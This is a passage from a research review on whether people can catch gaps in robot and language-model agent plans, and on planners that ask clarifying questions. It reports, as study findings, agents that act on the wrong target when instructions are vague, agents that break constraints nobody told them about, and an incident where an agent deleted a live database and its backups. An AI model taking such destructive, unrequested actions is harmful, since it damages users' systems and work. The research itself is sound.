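A question can rule out plans, but it can't add one that is impossible in the planner's model. If the lobby robot's human partner asks why it doesn't avoid the east corridor, the robot will produce a route through the west corridor. Comparing the two routes will show that the west one takes two minutes longer, but not whether any sensor has checked the east corridor. The constraint her question adds is also temporary, so the false entry stays in the robot's map even if she chooses the west route.

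She would learn more by asking about a route she knows is impossible. Suppose the robot proposed the west corridor and she asked why it hadn't chosen the east one. If it replied with a route through the rubble that it thought would work, she would know its map was out of date. But people mostly ask about alternatives they think might be better, so she would probably ask this only if she already suspected a gap.

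Krarup and colleagues also had 20 people question the warehouse plan. All of them saw the new plan next to the old one, and for half, the software also highlighted the differences and the costs. People with the highlighting were more satisfied with the explanations (a median of 4 out of 5, against 3) and asked more questions (5.1 on average, against 3.7). The reported p-value, about one in ten million, is too small for the reported test statistic and a sample of 20 people. The test probably treated each person's several answers as if they came from different people, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

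Some participants wanted the software to explain the reason for an action in words as well as show them another plan. The warehouse plan was already the best possible and had no errors for participants to find, so the study measured how satisfied they were with explanations of a good plan.

### Correcting the robot's model

Unlike a "why not?" question, a correction can permanently change the planning model. Users of Besch and colleagues' wheelchair-mounted arm can ask why the robot can't do something. If they contradict its answer, the software updates the robot's records.

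Besch and colleagues tried this on the real robot. At first it did not offer to grasp a greenish cup or a thermos bottle. After they corrected its records, it offered both tasks, and they completed them with the robot. The trial shows that a correction can unblock a task, but Besch and colleagues had built the system and knew where to look for the fault.

When the disagreement is about a missing object, the software can examine the camera image before it changes anything. It may suggest moving the wheelchair to get a better view. In 16 simulated situations, each run three times, its suggestions were right 78% of the time. If the robot still can't find the object, the user steers the arm towards it and the software adds the object to the records.

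Besch and colleagues also gave the camera images and the users' questions to a language model without access to the robot's records. It explained the failures much less accurately. The robot's false beliefs were evidently hard to guess from the scene alone, and a person looking at the same kitchen may have the same difficulty.

### When the machine looks for the person's mistakes

Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Mind, Not the Move*, reverse the roles. Their system, SENSEI, watches a person do a task and infers what the person has misunderstood. It starts with a complete and correct model of the task, written in PDDL, and compares the person's actions with an expert's. One neural network picks out the parts of the model the person seems to have wrong. Another predicts what the person believes instead, and the system uses this prediction to write a tip.

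Twenty people tested SENSEI in a cooking game. The researchers withheld two instructions from each, such as how to open a locked door. The players tried the game once, read SENSEI's tips, and tried again. SENSEI corrected about 90% of the misconceptions, and the overlap between the players' actions and the expert's rose from 74% to 84%. No one made a second attempt without tips, so some of this improvement may have come from practice.

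SENSEI also corrected many misconceptions that the players didn't have. Only about 56% of its corrections were right. Players got an average of 1.9 helpful tips per session and 1.6 that told them something they already knew. They still rated SENSEI's helpfulness at 4.27 out of 5, perhaps because an unnecessary tip takes only a few seconds to read.

A person who reviews a robot's plan must make the same kind of inference about the robot, with much less information. SENSEI has a correct model of the whole task, so it can treat a departure from the expert's behaviour as a sign of a mistake. The lobby robot's human partner knows about the rubble, but the robot may know more than she does about the rest of the building. If it plans to go east, she can't tell from the plan alone whether it lacks the report of the rubble or has found a way through.

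Suppose she starts with a 10% estimate that the robot lacks the report, in which case it will certainly go east. If it has the report, it will go east only if it has found a gap in the rubble, which she thinks happens one time in ten. After seeing the plan, her estimate should rise to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 53%

If robots found a gap half the time, her estimate would rise to only 18%. Both figures are far above one in thirty, the point at which a ten-second radio call becomes worthwhile, so she should call in either case. Treating the plan as evidence that the robot knows about the rubble would move her estimate in the wrong direction.

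SENSEI also works from a whole attempt at the task, in which a missing instruction can lead to a visible detour, whereas a reviewer sees only the plan. A plan that relies on a false assumption can look shorter and neater than a correct one. SENSEI's developers trained it on many simulated learners whose misconceptions they had chosen, but a human partner may see very few of a planner's mistakes, and nobody tells her what caused them.

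Teaching people how a robot works can make up for some of this. In *Why robots should be technical* (2020), participants watched three videos in which an interaction with a robot went wrong. Those who had learned about the robot's internal architecture and had also seen it visualised explained the errors correctly more often than the other groups. But the videos showed participants the robot's mistakes, a clue that someone reviewing a plan before execution doesn't have.

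### Finding errors in a plan

People tend to trust a plausible plan even when it is wrong. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people a language-model agent for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. Three of the agent's plans were correct and three were flawed. About half of the participants could edit the plans, and everyone said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result. Depending on the task and the group, 75% to 97% of participants judged the correct plans correctly, but only 3% to 27% judged the flawed ones correctly.

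Some of this trust was more reasonable than it looks, because the agent usually carried out one of the flawed plans correctly. The clearest failure came with a request to make two currency exchanges. The plan put both into a single step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, which participants had learned in a tutorial. Without editing, this plan failed every time, yet 80% to 89% of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it. When people could edit the plan, the agent still succeeded only 10% to 13% of the time.

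Editing also made the correct plans worse. In a task about setting alarms, the agent succeeded 89% to 95% of the time with its own plan but only 75% to 82% of the time when people could edit it. Across all six tasks, editing slightly lowered the average quality of the plans. The agent used GPT-3.5, and newer agents should make fewer mistakes in tasks like these.

A plan can seem right because readers imagine carrying it out themselves. *PerceptTwin* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has to put a mug in a fridge. People knew the robot had only one arm, but "pick up" still meant something different to them than it did for the robot. A person can pick up the mug and then open the fridge with the other hand, while a one-armed robot has to open the fridge first.

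At work, people may not read plans closely enough to notice such things. In interviews for *Waypoint* (2026), six users of coding agents described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them, or passing straight through the review. One would read at most a page before accepting. Another said they had learned to keep pressing Enter after repeated requests for confirmation. A third barely checked the finished code because they had already seen the plan, so they could miss a mistake in the plan and then miss it again in the code.

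Listing an agent's assumptions has had disappointing results so far. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that stated the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. They were checking work the agent had already done to answer a question, so the result may not apply to someone who has just heard about rubble and sees "east corridor assumed clear". Still, it shows that greater confidence is a poor sign that a review has worked. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people checked a programming agent's output and were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure.

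*CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of whether people can find errors in a planning model. In the study, 22 participants reviewed plans for a dump truck, two fire trucks and an ambulance to clear debris, rescue people and do other emergency work. In four of the six scenarios, the researchers planted five errors in the planner's data, such as a wrong speed or a forklift listed on the ambulance. Participants first judged whether the plan was sound. If they had doubts, they could ask why a vehicle wasn't doing a particular task and then correct the data.

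Half of the participants got explanations that included the planner's data about the vehicles and tasks. The others got a table comparing how long the two plans would take, or just an error message if their alternative was impossible.

| | Comparison of times | Explanation with the planner's data |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements before any explanation | 69.7% | 77.3% |
| Planted errors repaired | 29.5% | 62.7% |
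| Unnecessary changes, on average | 5.24 | 1.33 |
| Correct judgements at the end | 22.7% | 18.2% |

Before any explanation, participants judged the plans only slightly more accurately than if they had called every plan flawed. That answer would have been right in four of the six scenarios, or 67% of the time.

Seeing the planner's data helped participants make repairs. Those who saw it fixed about three of the five errors, while the others fixed one or two. A person who reads that the data lists an ambulance as capable of a job that needs a forklift can see what is wrong, whereas an error message doesn't show which entry to change.

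But the better explanations did not help people recognise when they had finished. In the group that saw only times, every scenario ended with errors still in the data, so more than three-quarters of the final judgements must have declared a faulty model correct. Fixing a few errors may have made people think they had found them all.

These participants had several advantages over a typical human partner. They knew the data might contain errors, they had tools for inspecting it, and each faulty model contained five errors, all in values the model already recorded. Under those conditions, many people could repair a planner's model once they could see its data. There is much less evidence that people can tell from a plausible plan that the planner is missing something, and none of these experiments tested a fact that the planning model had no term for.

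## Simulations and robot trials of planners that ask people for missing facts

If a planner asks for a missing fact, its human partner doesn't have to notice from the plan that the fact is missing. But the planner has to recognise that it is unsure and choose a question whose answer matters, and the person has to answer correctly. Most of the research has been on how to choose the question.

### Asking when several actions look right

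*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, an early method for robots that plan with a language model. In one example, someone asks a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The language model proposes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here". The model gives each choice a probability, and KnowNo keeps every choice above a threshold. If only one is left, the robot carries it out. If both bowls are left, the robot asks the person to choose.

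Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so Ren and colleagues set the threshold with a technique called conformal prediction. They label the correct action in 400 example tasks and look up the probability that the model gave it. They then set the threshold just low enough for the correct action to pass in the required share of the examples. If ε is the failure rate that the user accepts, then for a new task

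P(the correct action is among those kept) ≥ 1 − ε

There is a 1% chance that the 400 examples are too unrepresentative for this to hold. Otherwise the robot succeeds at least that often, because a person who sees the correct action among the choices will pick it. For tasks with several steps, the calculation uses the lowest probability given to the correct action at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

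The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the language model. GPT-3.5 was biased towards the last two choices on the list, but KnowNo still met its target for correct plans by asking for help more often. It asked in 86% of the kitchen tasks, compared with 67% with a better model.

It depends on four other conditions: new tasks must come from the same mix as the examples, the robot's description of the scene must be right, the robot must be able to carry out the action, and the person must answer correctly. A robot arm sorting toy food had a target of 75%. It asked at least one question in 92% of trials and completed 74%, compared with 38% without help. In the kitchen, with a target of 85%, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only about three-quarters of the tasks.

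KnowNo can also meet its average target while missing every case of a rare kind of gap. Suppose the robot in the lobby uses KnowNo with ε at 10%, and 20 of its 400 examples involve an outdated floor plan. In those 20, the language model gives the correct corridor a probability near zero because the map shows a shorter one as clear. The threshold can exclude the correct answer in about 40 examples, which could include all 20 of these. The robot would then drive to the rubble without asking every time its map was out of date, and still meet its target. If the user cut ε to 2%, the threshold could exclude the correct answer in only about eight examples. The threshold would therefore have to fall almost to zero, and the robot would ask about nearly every corridor.

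Later work tried to make planners more selective about when to ask. *Introspective Planning* (2024) found that KnowNo sometimes asked unnecessarily and sometimes went ahead when it should have asked. In its method, the language model explains what is ambiguous before the software decides which choices to keep, and this produced more precise lists of choices. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of current robotics, adds that people must be able to answer the question and the robot must be able to turn the reply into an action. KnowNo makes the reply easy to use by offering the robot's own actions as choices.

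### A tree of yes-or-no questions

A robot that asks which action to take may have to ask again at the next junction. MINT, the method of Fang and colleagues, asks for facts instead, which the planner can reuse. It narrows down a knowledge gap with yes-or-no questions, as follows:

1. Before deployment, a neural network practises on many random versions of the task. Sometimes it gets a full description of an unfamiliar object, and sometimes part of the description is hidden. It learns to estimate the average total reward of each action, and how much that total varies across the versions that fit the description.
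2. During a task, the robot's perception software flags an object it can't identify. If the value of the best action varies too much, the planner starts building a tree of possibilities.
3. The root of the tree represents complete ignorance about the object. The branches below it separate objects that affect movement from objects that affect reward, then divide these by the kind of effect, such as a bonus or a penalty. Further branches halve the range of possible strengths.
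4. The planner keeps splitting a branch until one action is clearly best or the tree reaches its maximum depth.
5. A language model merges branches that lead to the same action and writes the question that best separates the remaining actions.
6. The answer removes every branch that contradicts it. The planner repeats the process until one action is left or it reaches its limit on questions.

In step 4, the planner splits a branch if

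μ(best action) − μ(next best) ≤ λσ

Here μ is an action's average value, σ is the spread (standard deviation) of the best action's value, and λ is a setting, equal to 1 in this example. As before, the east corridor is worth 10 if clear and 2 if blocked, with equal chances, so its average is 6 and its spread is 4. If the west corridor is worth 5, east leads by only 1, and the planner asks.

If the west corridor is worth 8, however, west becomes the best action. Its value is certain, so the planner goes west without asking. Half the time, asking would have revealed that the east corridor was clear and gained the planner 2, so the question was worth 1 on average. Because the rule uses only the uncertainty of the best action, the planner can miss a shortcut whenever there is a safe alternative.

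Fang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much better the robot could do if it knew everything. Take two versions of the problem, with the true version somewhere between them. If J₁ and J₂ are the best possible totals in the two versions, then

best total in the true version ≤ min(J₁, J₂) + Δ

where Δ measures how much the two versions differ in their rewards and in the results of actions. If the best totals are 9 and 9.5 and Δ is 1, full knowledge could bring at most 10. Each answer brings the two versions closer together and makes Δ smaller. The theorem compares the best plans for different versions, so it doesn't directly limit the loss from following a plan that suits the wrong one.

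### MINT in three simulations

Fang and colleagues tested MINT in a grid maze, in a modified Pac-Man game, and with a drone in a simulated burning warehouse. The maze and the game contained unfamiliar objects that could block the way or carry a bonus or penalty. The drone had to rescue an injured person, and finding a second injured person in another room counted as a further success.

| Test | Best planner without questions | MINT |
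|---|---|---|
| Maze with five unfamiliar objects, average reward | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| Pac-Man, average score | 325 | 435 |
| Warehouse, first person rescued | 93% | 100% |
| Warehouse, hidden person rescued | 11% | 95% |

MINT needed between one and three questions per object. In the maze, language models that planned without asking questions reached the goal about as often as MINT did, but they tended to avoid the unfamiliar objects and so missed the bonuses.

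The Pac-Man test gives the best evidence that asking for facts is efficient. MINT scored 435 and asked about seven questions per game. Another method, which asked for the best move whenever it was unsure, scored 422 and asked 27 questions per game. The difference in scores could be due to chance. With a stricter limit, MINT asked about four questions per game and scored 411.

The warehouse trials were a weaker test of MINT's way of choosing questions, because Fang and colleagues replaced the trained network with a fixed tree there and the other planners could not ask anything. Those planners used models such as GPT-4o and o3, which are well behind current ones. A newer model might plan a better route through the smoke, but it still couldn't know who was behind a closed door. To separate the value of having the facts from the value of asking good questions, the researchers would have needed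 a planner that received all the facts at the start.

### Routes that depend on an answer

*Reasoning Knowledge-Gap in Drone Planning via LLM-based Active Elicitation* (Fang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapts MINT to drones that compare whole routes. If there is smoke ahead, the planner plots one route as if the smoke were safe to fly through and another as if it weren't. It asks a person only if the routes differ by more than a set amount. This lets it find a shortcut even when it already has a safe route.

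*Knowing When to Ask* extends the idea to several obstacles at once. Its search records both where the drone is and which doubtful obstacles are assumed to be passable. Entering the fire, for example, adds "the fire is passable" to the list. When the search reaches the goal, it saves the route with its assumptions and drops any unfinished route that needs at least the same assumptions, since that route can only be longer. It stops when it finds a route that needs no assumptions. The planner then has a list of routes, from the shortest to one that is safe whatever the answers are.

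To find the cheapest way of asking, it uses a recursive formula:

V(s) = min over U of [λ₁ + |U|λ₂ + E(V(s after the answers))]

Here *s* is what the planner knows, and *U* is the group of obstacles it asks about next. Starting a round of questions adds a penalty of λ₁, and each obstacle in the round adds λ₂. E is the average over the possible answers. V is zero once only one route fits the answers. The planner computes V for every state of knowledge, which is practical only when there are few obstacles. Each obstacle can be passable, impassable or unknown, so ten obstacles give 59,049 states.

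As an example with invented numbers, suppose the short route goes through a fire and a net, which are passable with probabilities 0.2 and 0.5. Each round of questions carries a penalty of 2, plus 1 per obstacle. If the first answer is "no", the planner can rule out the short route and stop asking.

| First round | Cost of first round | Chance of a second round | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
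| Fire | 3 | 0.2 | 3 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.6 |
| Net | 3 | 0.5 | 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5 |
| Both | 4 | 0 | 4 |

It is cheapest to ask about the fire first, because the answer will probably make the question about the net unnecessary. But this depends on the cost of an interruption. Asking about one obstacle at a time beats asking about both only if the chance of needing a second round is below

λ₂ / (λ₁ + λ₂)

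With the invented costs, that limit is one in three. The experiments in *Knowing When to Ask* set λ₁ at 10 and λ₂ at 1, which lowers the limit to one in eleven. The average cost would then be 13.2 if the planner asked about the fire first, 16.5 if it asked about the net first, and 12 if it asked about both together, so it should ask about both together.

The formula finds the lowest-cost questions that settle the route, but it doesn't check whether settling the route is worth that cost. In the invented example, the short route is open only one time in ten, so asking, at a cost of 3.6, is worthwhile only if the short route saves more than 36. If it saves less, the drone should take the safe route without asking, but the formula still makes it ask. The formula also treats obstacles as independent, although news that a fire is out makes it more likely that the smoke nearby is harmless.

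### Simulated and real flights

In the first drone simulation, the planner that couldn't ask questions succeeded in 77% of runs. The planner that asked selectively and the one that asked about every uncertainty both succeeded in every run, averaging 1.4 and 2.0 questions respectively. The selective planner asked fewer questions because in some layouts the smoke was too far from the route to matter.

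Fang, Yu and colleagues also ran 20 trials with a real quadrotor, which had to fetch medicine from one of several boxes and take it to an injured person. It succeeded in 35% of trials when it asked no questions, about the rate expected from guessing among three boxes, and in every trial when it asked questions. With only 20 trials, the true failure rate with questions could be as high as 14%.

In the simulations for *Knowing When to Ask*, a planner that could not ask questions succeeded in 71% of runs with one kind of uncertainty and 40% of runs with several. When it could ask, it succeeded in every run and asked 56.8% fewer questions than a planner that asked about everything.

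The real flights used three spoken commands. Two didn't specify which box to use, and the planner that never asked questions went to the wrong one both times. The selective planner succeeded with all three commands. It asked 1.3 questions on average, compared with 2.7 for the planner that always asked, a 51.9% reduction that *Knowing When to Ask* describes as a lower interaction cost. The reduction in time was smaller, from 13.4 seconds to 11.8.

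A robot can sometimes learn what a person intends by watching them. The same system estimates a person's next task from their position and direction of movement, then joins them if the task needs two or chooses a different task if it doesn't. In real trials, a drone and a ground robot driven by a person finished 25% sooner this way than when the drone always went to the nearest unfinished task. Such an estimate could have helped Johnson and colleagues' block-carrying agent, but that agent couldn't see its partner.

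### When people answer wrongly

All of these planners treat an answer as true. In MINT's tests, the answers came from another language model that had full information, and Ren and colleagues assume that the person helps faithfully. But an operator may not know whether smoke is safe to fly through, especially if she sees it only through the drone's camera.

A small error rate can matter a great deal when the answer is surprising. Suppose again that the fire is passable with probability 0.2, and that operators answer correctly nine times out of ten. After a "yes", the probability that the drone can pass is

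(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

The planner treats the answer as certain and removes every branch that contradicts it, so about three times in ten it would fly into a fire it couldn't pass. A second "yes" from someone who hadn't heard the first would raise the probability that the answer is correct to 95%. For KnowNo, the simplest correction is to add the person's failure rate to the planner's own, ε. If ε is 25% and the person's mistakes ruin another 5% of tasks, the guaranteed success rate falls from 75% to 70%.

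In *ProCompNav*, Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how wrong answers affect a robot's search. Their simulated robot must find the particular object a user has in mind, such as a cabinet, in an unfamiliar building. It collects several candidates and asks yes-or-no questions to narrow them down, such as whether there is a TV on top. A language model plays the user. The robot found the right object in 23.7% of searches, which fell to 19.9% when the researchers reversed 10% of the answers and to 17.1% when they reversed 20%.

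The robot asked roughly two questions per search, so these losses are nearly as large as they would be if every wrong answer had ruined a search. Once the robot has ruled out the right object, it can't reconsider it. A rival method that asked open-ended questions started with a lower success rate, 17.5%, but fell only to 16.9% when 20% of the answers it received were altered. The altered replies still contained other correct details, whereas a reversed "yes" contains nothing else that could correct the error.

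Replacing 20% of the answers with "I don't know" did less harm, lowering success to 21.2%, because the robot could ask about something else. People should therefore have an easy way to say they don't know. Even an honest answer can mislead if the question is vague. In about a quarter of the searches where the robot ruled out the right object, a second language model disagreed with the simulated user's answer. Kwon and colleagues note that people may differ over whether a shade counts as light brown.

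A planner can also allow for people's mistakes in advance. *HARPS* (2021) describes a robot that combines its own observations with reports from a simulated person. The researchers varied the person's accuracy and the accuracy the robot assumed. A person who was right half the time gave the robot no significant advantage over working alone. The robot did slightly better when it assumed the person was less reliable, though the assumed accuracy had no clear effect overall.

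### When people are busy

Simulated people usually answer at once, but a human partner may be doing something else. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), 20 people supervised a real four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area. They also had to keep checking photographs of objects the robot had detected. If the robot got stuck, they could send it to a point on the map.

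Each person did three ten-minute sessions. In one, the robot never asked for help. In another, it sent an alert whenever it had barely moved or had found no new ground for a fixed time. In the third, it used a policy, trained on 134 simulated explorations, to ask for help when it was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to help.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
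| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | None | 47% | 63% |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Multiplying the averages gives roughly eight useful alerts per session with the fixed rule and seven with the learned policy. The fixed rule also produced about nine alerts that led to no useful help, compared with four for the learned policy. The learned policy may have helped mainly by reducing fruitless interruptions, although better timing could also explain the result. Participants rated the two kinds of alert as equally useful, so their ratings would not have shown the difference.

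Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, also found that a robot can get more help by asking less. They used data from an online study to model how helpful people in an office would be to a robot. With this model, the robot received more help than with simpler models and asked 1.2 times less often.

The form of a question affects how much attention people need to answer it. In an online study by Kwon and colleagues, people typically took 2.7 seconds to answer a yes-or-no question and 9.3 seconds to answer an open-ended one. All 20 participants preferred the yes-or-no format, perhaps partly because the open-ended method asked about twice as many questions. In another study, 14 of 20 participants preferred to answer three questions together rather than about a minute apart.

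Those participants answered each question about a second faster when the questions came together. That is a much smaller penalty for interruption than in the drone experiments, which penalized starting a round ten times as much as asking about an obstacle. But the measurement doesn't include the time people need to return to their own work. Until someone measures that, it is hard to say whether the drone should ask about the fire alone or about the fire and the net together.

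Jiang and colleagues paired each person with only one robot. With a fleet, questions can pile up, as they did for Waymo's driverless taxis during the San Francisco power cut.

### Gaps that prompt no question

All these planners ask only after some sign of trouble. KnowNo asks only when at least two choices are above its threshold, Jiang and colleagues' robot only when it is making poor progress, and MINT and the drones only when their perception software has flagged an object. The lobby robot's outdated floor plan produces none of these signs before the robot sets off.

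The researchers also made the gaps easy to recognise by using blue blocks as the unfamiliar objects in the maze and a white rectangle in Pac-Man. No trial included a false fact that the robot was confident about and only its human partner knew was wrong. The success rates therefore measure how well a robot can fill a gap once it has found one.

Finding the gap in the robot's knowledge can be the larger problem even in a task designed around questions. In 436 of the 634 searches that failed in Kwon and colleagues' main test, the right object was never among the robot's candidates, so better questions about those candidates couldn't have identified it. The robot can discover the omission if an answer rules out every candidate, and it then goes back to exploring. KnowNo's "an option not listed here" also lets a person supply something the planner left out, but only when the robot asks.

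A designer could program the lobby robot to allow for errors in its map, for example by assigning a 5% chance of blockage to every corridor that nobody had checked since the fire. That is above the one-in-thirty limit at which a ten-second call becomes worthwhile. The robot could ask one question about its whole route, such as "Is any part of this route blocked?", instead of asking about every corridor in the building. But this works only for dangers that the designer has thought of.

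An open-ended question, such as "Have you heard anything about the east side of the building?", could reveal a danger the designer hadn't thought of. Based on the times in Kwon and colleagues' study, answering it would take about as long as answering three or four yes-or-no questions, still less than the assumed ten-second call. If the planner had no term for the danger, the robot would have to stop and let its human partner decide. None of these trials tested such a question, so they don't show how often a busy person would think to mention the rubble.

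## Tests of language-model agents given incomplete instructions

A robot whose planning model has no term for gas can't use a report of a gas leak. Language-model agents mostly avoid this problem because they can take in, or ask about, anything a person can put into words. But nobody can list what these agents know, because a language model's general knowledge is stored in billions of numbers, which a designer can't search for "east corridor" as they could a PDDL file. An agent's information about a particular job comes mostly from its context, which is the text it has to work with: the request, the files it has opened and the results of its commands.

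Much of what the user knows is missing from that text. In the interviews for *Waypoint*, one developer described a plan made impossible by a network restriction documented only deep in another team's wiki. Another said some constraints existed only "in someone's head".

A PDDL planner usually treats a missing fact as false, whereas a language model tends to assume whatever is usual for that kind of job. These guesses are often right, so short instructions can be enough, but the finished plan may not show which details came from the user and which came from the model.

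### Hiding part of a task

Researchers can test how agents handle missing information by removing part of a complete task description. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) started with 500 detailed reports of problems in real software. A language model shortened each report, cutting most of the code samples and error messages. Agents then tried to fix the software using the full report, the short one, or the short one plus a simulated user they could question. GPT-4o played the user, with access to the full report and a list of the files that needed changing. If these didn't contain the answer to a question, it replied that it didn't have the information.

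When required to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems as it did with the full reports, and Llama 3.1 solved 54% as many. The instructions made asking compulsory because the agents hardly ever asked otherwise. The results therefore show how much the answers helped, but not whether an agent would have noticed that it needed them.

A second experiment tested that. Each agent received either a full or a short report and could choose whether to ask.

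| Model | What the instructions said about asking | Short reports with no question | Full reports with an unnecessary question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Allowed if anything is unclear | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Critical to success | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Allowed if anything is unclear | 81% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Critical to success | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Allowed if anything is unclear | 57% | 46% |
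| Llama 3.1 70B | Critical to success | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Either | 100% | 0% |

Stronger encouragement made Llama ask questions about nearly every report, complete or not. Only Sonnet 4 improved on both measures. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it fixes software from full reports about as well as Sonnet 4, so skill at a task doesn't guarantee that a model will notice incomplete instructions. All of these models are now well behind the best.

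The Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per problem and learned nearly as much as Qwen did with six. Deepseek-v2 often asked about technical details that a user wouldn't know.

An agent that doesn't ask about a missing detail may not need it. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *LHAW* by having agents attempt each incomplete task and seeing whether the results changed. They sorted 285 tasks this way, from those where the missing detail decides the outcome to those where it makes no difference.

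### The gaps that agents miss

For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed different kinds of information from 48 computer tasks, such as setting file permissions or writing a sales report. They tested five models, each with four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context). Each row of the table shows averages over 2,880 runs. In the table, "context" means inputs and sources that the agent needs.

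| What was missing | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Did both, if questions had been answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| A constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. To estimate what answers would have been worth, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run that contained a question with the same agent's average on the complete task:

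estimated success = (1 − *C*) × *J* + *C* × *F*

*C* is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, *J* is 1 if it succeeded without an answer, and *F* is its success rate with complete instructions. The estimate is generous because it assumes that one question recovers all the missing information.

An agent without a goal usually gets stuck and may then ask. An agent that doesn't know about a constraint finishes as often as usual but violates it every time. The small gain in the last row implies that agents asked in only about one in twenty of these runs. The missing constraint is an unrecognised gap because the request looks complete to the agent.

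Even if it seems harsh to fail an agent for breaking a rule that nobody told it, a user who had the rule in mind would still find it broken, and the finished work might not show the violation. However, a success rate of exactly zero suggests that the tasks steered agents towards the forbidden step, perhaps because the restricted tools were next to the ordinary ones.

Agents are more likely to ask for clarification when they can see several possible targets. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 32 versions of the instructions for each of 69 software operations tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code. They varied how clearly the instructions stated the purpose, how precisely they identified the target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one. The agents ran without approval checks and used models such as Claude Haiku 4.5,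 which are not among today's strongest.

When the instructions named the exact target, 68% of the runs in which an agent acted were safe, meaning the agent did what the user intended and nothing more. With the vaguest descriptions of the target, only 9% were safe, and in 75% the agent acted on something it shouldn't have. Agents asked the user questions more often as the target became less certain, since they could ask which of several candidates the user meant. But they asked less often with the vaguest statements of purpose than with moderately vague ones, perhaps because they had nothing specific to ask about.

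The possible damage barely affected how often agents acted, which was in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones, even though under the rule for radio calls a larger loss *L* should make an agent ask at a lower probability of being wrong. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent that was reportedly working on a test system deleted the live database and its backups.

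How often an agent asks questions depends on the harness as well as the model. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, but in only 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a dedicated tool for it.

### What the newest models ask

Newer models still rarely ask questions unless asking is part of the task. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who leave some requirements unsaid, mostly in tasks about finding information. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%.

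The models asked 609 questions in total, of which only 24% concerned something the user had left out. Another 53% concerned something the user had already said, and the rest had nothing to do with any requirement. Even when agents asked about an omitted requirement on the information tasks, they went on to meet it in only 10 of 33 cases. The simulated user may not have given a useful answer, or the agent may not have used it.

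*AppWorld-UL* (2026) mixes incomplete requests with impossible ones and ones that need the user's approval. The best system completed 48.6% of its 516 tasks.

Agents do much better when their main job is to find out what someone wants. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on a real four-month project to build a system that turns questions into database queries. A language model played the customer, using a fact sheet with 17 requirements from the project. The customer opened with a vague request, and the agent had to ask questions and then write up the requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 recovered 82% of the facts missing from the opening request and GPT-6.1 Sol 75%, while models with downloadable weights recovered 42% to 49%.

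More detail in the opening request didn't reliably help. Fourteen of the facts were missing from every version of the request. Claude models drew out 71% of these when the request was vaguest, but only 54% when it was most detailed. A fuller request may look complete enough that the agent stops asking questions.

Agents also lost facts after hearing them. The customer disclosed 4,122 facts over all the runs, and the agents left 874 of them (21%) out of the final document. In one run, Grok 4.7 recovered 82% of the facts but left out an essential one, how fast the system had to be. A customer who has answered a question will naturally assume that the agent now has the answer, much as pilots assumed that the flight computer would apply a new cruise speed to the descent. The percentages are rough because a language model did the scoring, and it agreed with a human check on only 71% of its judgements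 about which facts were recovered.

Some questions were about details the customer had never decided. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol asked when the timer for measuring speed should start and stop. The customer had no answer, so the agent recorded the question as open instead of guessing.

### Simulated users and real ones

A simulated user's rules determine which of an agent's questions get useful answers. In *MultiVerse* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash plays the user. It answers direct questions using a short list of hidden details and declines to answer anything else. It followed its guidelines in 97 of the 100 conversations that the researchers checked. *MultiVerse* cites an audit that found errors in 40% to 47% of conversations with an earlier simulator, the one in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

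The simulated user in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) reveals a detail only if the question matches it. If an agent asks "any requirements for your meal?", it gets the one detail that fits those words, even if others nearly match. A real person might mention both an allergy and a budget. Such rules favour narrow questions over open-ended ones.

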